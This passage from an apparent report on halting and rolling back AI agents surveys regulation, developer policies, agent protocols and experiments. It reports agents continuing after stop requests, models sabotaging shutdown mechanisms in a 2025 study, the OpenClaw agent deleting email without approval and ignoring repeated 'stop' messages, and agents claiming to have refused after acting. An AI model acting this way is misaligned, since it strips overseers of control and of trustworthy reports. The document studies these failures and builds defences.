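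Whoever controls the agent's environment has to reverse the agent's effects, and Bengio and colleagues say that party may be the firm using the agent, the platform provider or both. The rule is easy to apply when all the effects are inside a sandbox. In the payroll case, though, the agent might run on a cloud company's computers while its changes are in two payroll systems and 400 employees' inboxes. The cloud company could restore the agent's files but probably couldn't delete the copied records or correct the emails. The firm would have to do that, possibly with help from the payroll software's supplier.

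The duty applies "when necessary", with no test for when that is and no specified state to restore. Article 14 of the AI Act has a narrower provision, which lets overseers "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a system. That may be enough for a rejected loan application, which a bank employee can reconsider, but an agent's output may already have changed several other systems.

Bengio and colleagues also collect more specific guidance on how to undo an agent's actions. Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI call for mandatory undo mechanisms and immediate rollback when an agent behaves abnormally. Immediate rollback limits how long a bad change can do harm, but it can also erase other people's work, such as an employee's change of bank account.

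IBM's framework begins with milder steps, such as slowing an agent's tool calls or isolating sensitive resources, and reserves a permanent kill switch for critical cases. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. One-click control is valuable in an emergency, but someone has to decide beforehand whether the click freezes the agent or starts a wind-down.

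The Singapore guidance doesn't cover permanently retiring an agent. Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work, which they say should include deleting or exporting data, revoking passwords, ending subagents and background tasks, and preserving evidence for audits. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a firm that deletes 400 unwanted payroll records to protect its staff's privacy may also delete the evidence of what the agent did.

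### What developers ask of their companies and their models

Developers publish policies that bind themselves and separate rules for how their models should behave. In the policies, "stop" mostly means to stop developing or releasing a model. Perez finds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, and that Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model from release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development at a critical level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. None of the three policies provides for halting a model that is already running.

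Even a halt to development can be partial. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It continued developing Astra, but paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments.

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off its features, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs. If turning off a faulty feature takes two hours, the payroll firm has to start at least two hours before the next pay run. But Perez notes that the standard is written as if these abilities already exist and doesn't require anyone to build them.

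Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here includes not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object to an instruction to stop, but it should not resist it through deception or sabotage.

The constitution also says that Claude should raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline it beforehand instead of stopping halfway through.

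An agent could misread the surgeon passage as a reason to finish after someone tells it to stop. The passage is about Claude's own doubts, though, and the priority on human oversight should lead Claude to stop when a person with the authority to stop it tells it to. If Claude were moving the payroll and the head of payroll typed "stop", it should not copy the remaining 600 records. The concern about half-finished work does support unlocking the old system before switching off, provided the head of payroll allows it. The constitution doesn't describe such a wind-down or set a time limit for one.

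OpenAI's Model Spec rules out models pursuing goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. A September 2025 revision added rules for highly autonomous agents. The agent and the user should agree on what the agent may do and which side effects are acceptable. The agreement must include a "shutdown timer", a time or condition at which the agent stops unless the user renews its permission. The agent should also prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

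A timer protects a user who forgets about an agent or can't reach it. It determines when the agent stops but not how it should leave the work. If the payroll agent's permission ran out at record 400, the old system could still be locked. The agent would have to start winding down before the timer ran out, which it can do because it knows the deadline. A sudden stop request gives no warning, so the constitution's discussion of half-finished work is more relevant there, even though it was written for a different situation.

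Both sets of rules depend on the model following them. Perez concludes that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a stop, and that enforcement must depend on controls the agent cannot alter or bypass. The rules can still influence what an agent does in any time it has before those controls take effect.

### What "cancelled" means in agent software

When an agent uses a tool or hands work to another agent, a stop request has to travel through the software that connects them. Two widely used standards for these connections are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. Under both, cancellation is a request that may fail.

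In the November 2025 version of MCP, a program cancels an ordinary request by sending a notice that identifies it and may give a reason. The receiver should stop the work, free the resources it was using and send no further response. It may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

So if the payroll agent asks a tool to copy a batch of 50 records, cancels the request and hears nothing, the tool may have stopped after 20 or may still be copying. The agent has to check the new system to find out. The tool's reply may also already be on its way when the agent cancels, and MCP advises the agent to ignore a reply that arrives after that. This simplifies communication between the programs, but the late reply might be the only notice that all 50 records were copied, so it would be safer to log it for the staff.

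The same version of MCP includes an experimental feature that gives each longer task a status the sender can check. When the receiver accepts a cancellation, it should try to stop the work and must mark the task as cancelled. The status must stay that way even if the work continues and finishes, so a task marked as cancelled could have copied every record. Earlier in 2026, one company's "Stop All" button removed a task from the display while its command kept running. A developer who relied on the MCP status alone could reproduce that fault while following the standard.

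A2A makes a refusal more visible. In version 0.3, released in 2025, one agent asks another to cancel a task, and the second agent tries to, but doesn't guarantee success. If the task can't be cancelled, for example because it has already finished, the second agent returns an error, so the first agent at least has a signal that it must do something else.

A2A doesn't prescribe what an agent should do when a task it started can't be canceled. Suppose the payroll agent has asked a bank's agent to pay 400 people, and the bank's agent returns an error because it can no longer cancel the payments. The payroll agent could ask the bank to recall the money, mark those employees as paid in the old system or leave the decision to the staff. Marking them as paid is probably the best first step, because it prevents a second payment and staff can undo the marking if the payments turn out to have failed.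 But if the harness cut off the payroll agent as soon as it sent the cancellation, the agent would never see the error, so the harness has to pass the error to someone who can act on it.

Restarting is simpler under A2A than under most of the laws, but only technically. Once a task has finished, failed or been cancelled, nobody can restart it, and any further work needs a new task. The new task doesn't automatically include information about which of the 1,000 records are already in the new system or whether the old system is still locked, so the developer must make sure the first agent saves that information.

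## How current AI agents respond when told to stop

An AI agent may receive a stop request and carry on working. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested this with the Recuse Signal, a short text in which a server asks an agent to stay away or stop working. Munirathinam compares it to robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated visitors not to read certain pages. Nothing forces the software to comply with either.

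The signal's "halt" instruction is unusually specific about what stopping involves. An agent that receives it must stop its current operation. It should take only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, then report why it stopped and what it had done. This applies even if the task is unfinished, or if the agent's plan or original instructions imply that it should continue.

For the payroll agent at record 400, reaching a safe state would mean unlocking the old system without copying the other 600 records. But the rules partly conflict, because ceasing means issuing no further commands, and unlocking a system takes a command. The notice sent to agents includes the ban on further commands but not the step to a safe state, so an agent that had seen only the notice would probably leave the system locked. The signal can also give a reason for the halt, such as an operator's request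 or a suspected intrusion. An agent could use this to choose between a wind-down and an immediate halt, but under the rules it should behave the same way whatever the reason.

### Forty requests and no stops

Munirathinam asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to check the health of a live server by reporting things like disk space and memory use. The agents could run only commands that read information. They received the halt after the first or second command, at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20. In 20 more runs with no halt, the agents always finished the check.

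None of the 40 agents that received the halt stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the check. No agent mentioned the halt when it was in a command's output, while all 20 that received it in the conversation did, though they tended to finish the job first.

Munirathinam acknowledges that an agent that runs two more harmless commands before reporting the halt may be wrapping up rather than defying the request. But the commands changed nothing on the server, so the agent had nothing to wrap up and could have stopped safely after any of them. A payroll agent that behaved this way would copy the remaining 600 records before acknowledging the stop request.

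Agents had better reason to ignore the halt when it appeared in a command's output, because attackers sometimes hide instructions in text that an agent will read. Munirathinam concedes that a hostile server could use the signal to manipulate an agent. The 20 runs with the halt in the conversation are therefore better evidence about obedience, but there were only ten for each model. Zero stops in ten runs is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 31%.

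Munirathinam later repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, putting the halt in the command output. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The task and the server were the same, so the difference almost certainly comes from the models.

An agent's willingness to turn down a task doesn't reliably predict whether it will stop one it has started. In a separate test, agents saw a login notice asking them to withdraw before starting. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. Munirathinam concludes that requests work better before a task than during one, and thinks the drive to finish a task is part of the reason. The OpenAI models' results fit that conclusion. Gemini's point the other way if anything, since it stopped in 16 runs during a task, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. In an earlier login test,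 GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs, which suggested more reliable behaviour than the larger test found.

The earlier login test also showed that agents differ in whose request they follow. When their instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, despite the server's notice. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew in every run, as did Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in both of its runs. Deferring to the server protects it when an agent's claim of permission is false. But if the payroll software's supplier could halt the move by sending a notice, the head of payroll would no longer have sole control over when it stops.

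### Letting the harness decide

In a final experiment, Munirathinam used software in the harness to stop the agent instead of relying on the model. The software scanned every tool result for the halt signal and ended the run as soon as it found one. On a simulated task with six models and 20 runs per model, it stopped all 120 runs. It raised no false alarms in 60 runs without a signal.

When the models had to decide for themselves whether to stop on the same task, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs. The other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in five or fewer. Across the 120 runs, agents took 195 actions after the halt.

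Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn once the harness detects the signal. The test mainly showed that the software worked with six models that call tools in different ways. Like any immediate halt, this one would leave the payroll agent's lock in place and would not stop anything running outside the harness.

Scanning text for a stop signal is also weak because anyone who can write something the agent will read can stop it. If an employee typed the signal into the address field of her payroll record, the harness might halt the move when the agent read that record. Sending the stop command through a separate channel that only the principal can use avoids this.

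All these tests used short tasks and models that are no longer among the strongest, such as GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The large differences between models on the same task are more useful, because they give companies a reason to test the particular model they plan to use.

### Resisting a shutdown

Munirathinam's agents ignored the halt but did nothing to prevent anyone from switching them off. A 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found more active resistance. According to Munirathinam, the researchers warned models mid-task that their computing environment would shut down before they could finish. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models interfered with the shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow it, in some conditions up to 97% of the time.

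The 97% figure is the highest rate, not a typical one, and it doesn't explain why a model resisted. The model may have valued staying on, or it may have given more weight to the instruction to finish the task than to the instruction to allow the shutdown. Telling the model clearly that a shutdown cancels the task could help in the second case but might do little in the first. The study's title, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, emphasises the unfinished work.

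Instructions can also make agents more likely to stop. Munirathinam describes a study by Bonagiri and colleagues in which explicitly telling agents to quit when they were not confident made them safer in simulated tasks while barely reducing their usefulness. However, those agents quit because they were unsure, and a principal may want to stop an agent that is confident.

In both Munirathinam's tests and the shutdown study, the agent had already received a request or a warning. Neither tested whether an agent would arrange its work beforehand so that stopping it would be too disruptive.

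### The OpenClaw inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said an agent had kept clearing out her email after she told it to stop. She was using OpenClaw, open-source software for running an agent on the user's own computer. She had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

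In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compacts a long session by shortening its earlier parts. Yue thought compaction had removed her instruction to wait.

A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the machine.

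Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting without approval. It is a weaker explanation for why the agent kept deleting after the three stop messages, because those messages were new. The model may have read them and carried on, or the software may have held them back until the current run ended. According to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, there are no public session logs and no account from OpenClaw's developers, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

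The wording of the messages may have mattered too. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw already had a built-in response to a plain "stop". According to its release notes, *openclaw 2026.2.24*, a version numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run. The earlier version therefore probably treated at least those two messages as ordinary conversation and left the response to the model.

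Even in the new version, a stop phrase works only if it is the whole message, presumably so that a request like "stop at the March invoices" doesn't end the run. The rule is sensible for everyday use, but someone watching an agent delete her email needs a way to stop it that is as simple as a machine's emergency stop button.

Killing the processes was a suitable way to stop this agent. It had either moved each email or left it alone, so an immediate halt left little work half finished, and Yue could move the messages back later.

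It is less clear how many emails Yue lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that the agent deleted hundreds, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports the agent's own account, which was that it had trashed and archived hundreds. Archived messages stay in the account. The commands in the screenshot were for Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored most of the emails. The public record does not show whether she did.

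Windows Central reports that the agent apologised afterwards and said it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. According to Tom's Hardware, what an agent saves in its memory file effectively survives compaction, so the new rule was less likely to be lost there than in the conversation. But it still depended on the model following it. A harness that blocked all deletions without Yue's confirmation would have protected her even if the model had lost the rule.

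### Changing the task halfway

People also interrupt agents to change a task rather than end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests this with 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. About 60% of the way through each task, measured by the number of steps the agent took in an uninterrupted run, the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or drops a detail. The user never tells the agent to stop altogether.

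When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44%, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, completed about 23%. Most successes came within the first ten actions.

Some of the failures behind these scores are probably due to the ordinary difficulty of the tasks, not to the interruptions. Zou and colleagues mainly compare the scores with runs in which the agent never received the new information, rather than runs in which it had the full request from the start. For each model, the added requirement turned a success into a failure in only one to five of the 165 tasks.

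In one unsuccessful run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. The agent left the starting point on the map page unchanged and reported times for the wrong route. Zou and colleagues note that an agent may acknowledge an update like this without correcting the page. Stop requests could fail in the same way. If the head of payroll typed "stop, but unlock the old system first", the agent might reply that it understood and leave the system locked.

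An agent's report of what it did can also be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models could recognise when not to act. In some failures, the agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A principal should therefore check the report an agent gives in response to the Recuse Signal against the harness's log.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Experiments can test whether a model obeys a stop request, but in most reported AI incidents nobody interrupted the system. Perez studied 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident, each without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible.

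Perez set the questions in advance, resolved the models' disagreements by fixed rules, and personally decided those about agents or physical harm. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm and found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213 (about 80%).

In about 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. They could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. Still, the main finding seems fairly secure, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

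The 80% is not the chance that an AI system will ignore a stop request, because the database covers things that went wrong and probably misses many cases in which someone stopped a system in time. Perez also didn't count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. Many other incidents involved deepfakes or misinformation, where there may have been no continuing task to interrupt.

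When a stop did happen, it usually came from an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff that acted in real time | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Perez attributes 506 of these to a lack of legal or institutional authority and 126 to a lack of technology that someone would have had to build. That split depends heavily on counting harms from content such as deepfakes as legal gaps.

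In 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, the missing element was technical. But only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so the finding is more relevant to robotaxis than to an agent moving payroll records.

Perez identified 120 incidents involving agentic systems and found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system trying to stay on. The car may have been heading for a safer place to pull over, which would have looked much the same to the officer. Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which doesn't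 include the OpenClaw incident because it was added in June.

### Scoring the wind-down and the undoing

Munirathinam counts an agent as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. That works for a server check in which every command is harmless, but it would give misleading results for the payroll agent. Suppose the head of payroll types "stop" just after the agent has finished copying record 400, and nobody else intervenes before payday except as shown:

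| What the agent does next | Further commands | Counts as stopped? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Yes | The new system pays 400 people and 600 get nothing |
| Cancels the new pay run, unlocks the old system and leaves a note | 3 | No | Staff can pay all 1,000 people from the old system |
| Copies the other 600 records | 600 | No | The new system pays all 1,000 people, but the agent has completed the task it was told to stop |

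Under this measure, the agent that does the most damage passes, and the other two get the same failing grade. Munirathinam acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish a graceful wind-down from disregard. In the paper's first login test, counting commands would have misclassified four Claude Code runs because the server's notice arrived together with the result of the agent's first command, so Munirathinam judged those runs by how the agent responded. A tester could judge a wind-down in a similar way, by checking what each later command was for and what state it left.

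The safety tests that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 come closest to scoring how well a model undoes its work. They include a test of whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidentally destroying data. *GPT-5.5* (2026), an unofficial summary of the results, gives the model 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.86. The model scored 0.52 for reverting its own changes without damaging the user's work, up from 0.18.

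The payroll agent would need this second skill to delete its 400 copied records without losing the new bank details an employee entered since. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52, which suggests that it often failed at this. The test doesn't appear to involve a stop request, so it may not show whether a model would start undoing its work when told to, or leave it alone when the principal wants it kept.

OpenAI's later results are encouraging but are less direct evidence about stopping. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the scope its users have authorised. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A stop request withdraws authority, so a model that respects the limits of its authority should be more likely to stop. But noticing that those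 limits have changed in the middle of a task is harder than following limits set at the start. OpenAI also describes monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity from outside the model.

Other researchers study undoing as a way to help an agent finish its task. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for returning to an earlier state when its approach is failing, while keeping a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working context and its environment and lets it try again with a memory of earlier attempts. After a stop request, a principal would want the restored state without the new attempt. The first system could probably be adapted for this. Its tool only takes the agent's reason for going back and can't itself change the environment, so the harness could carry out the same rollback at the principal's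 request and then end the session.
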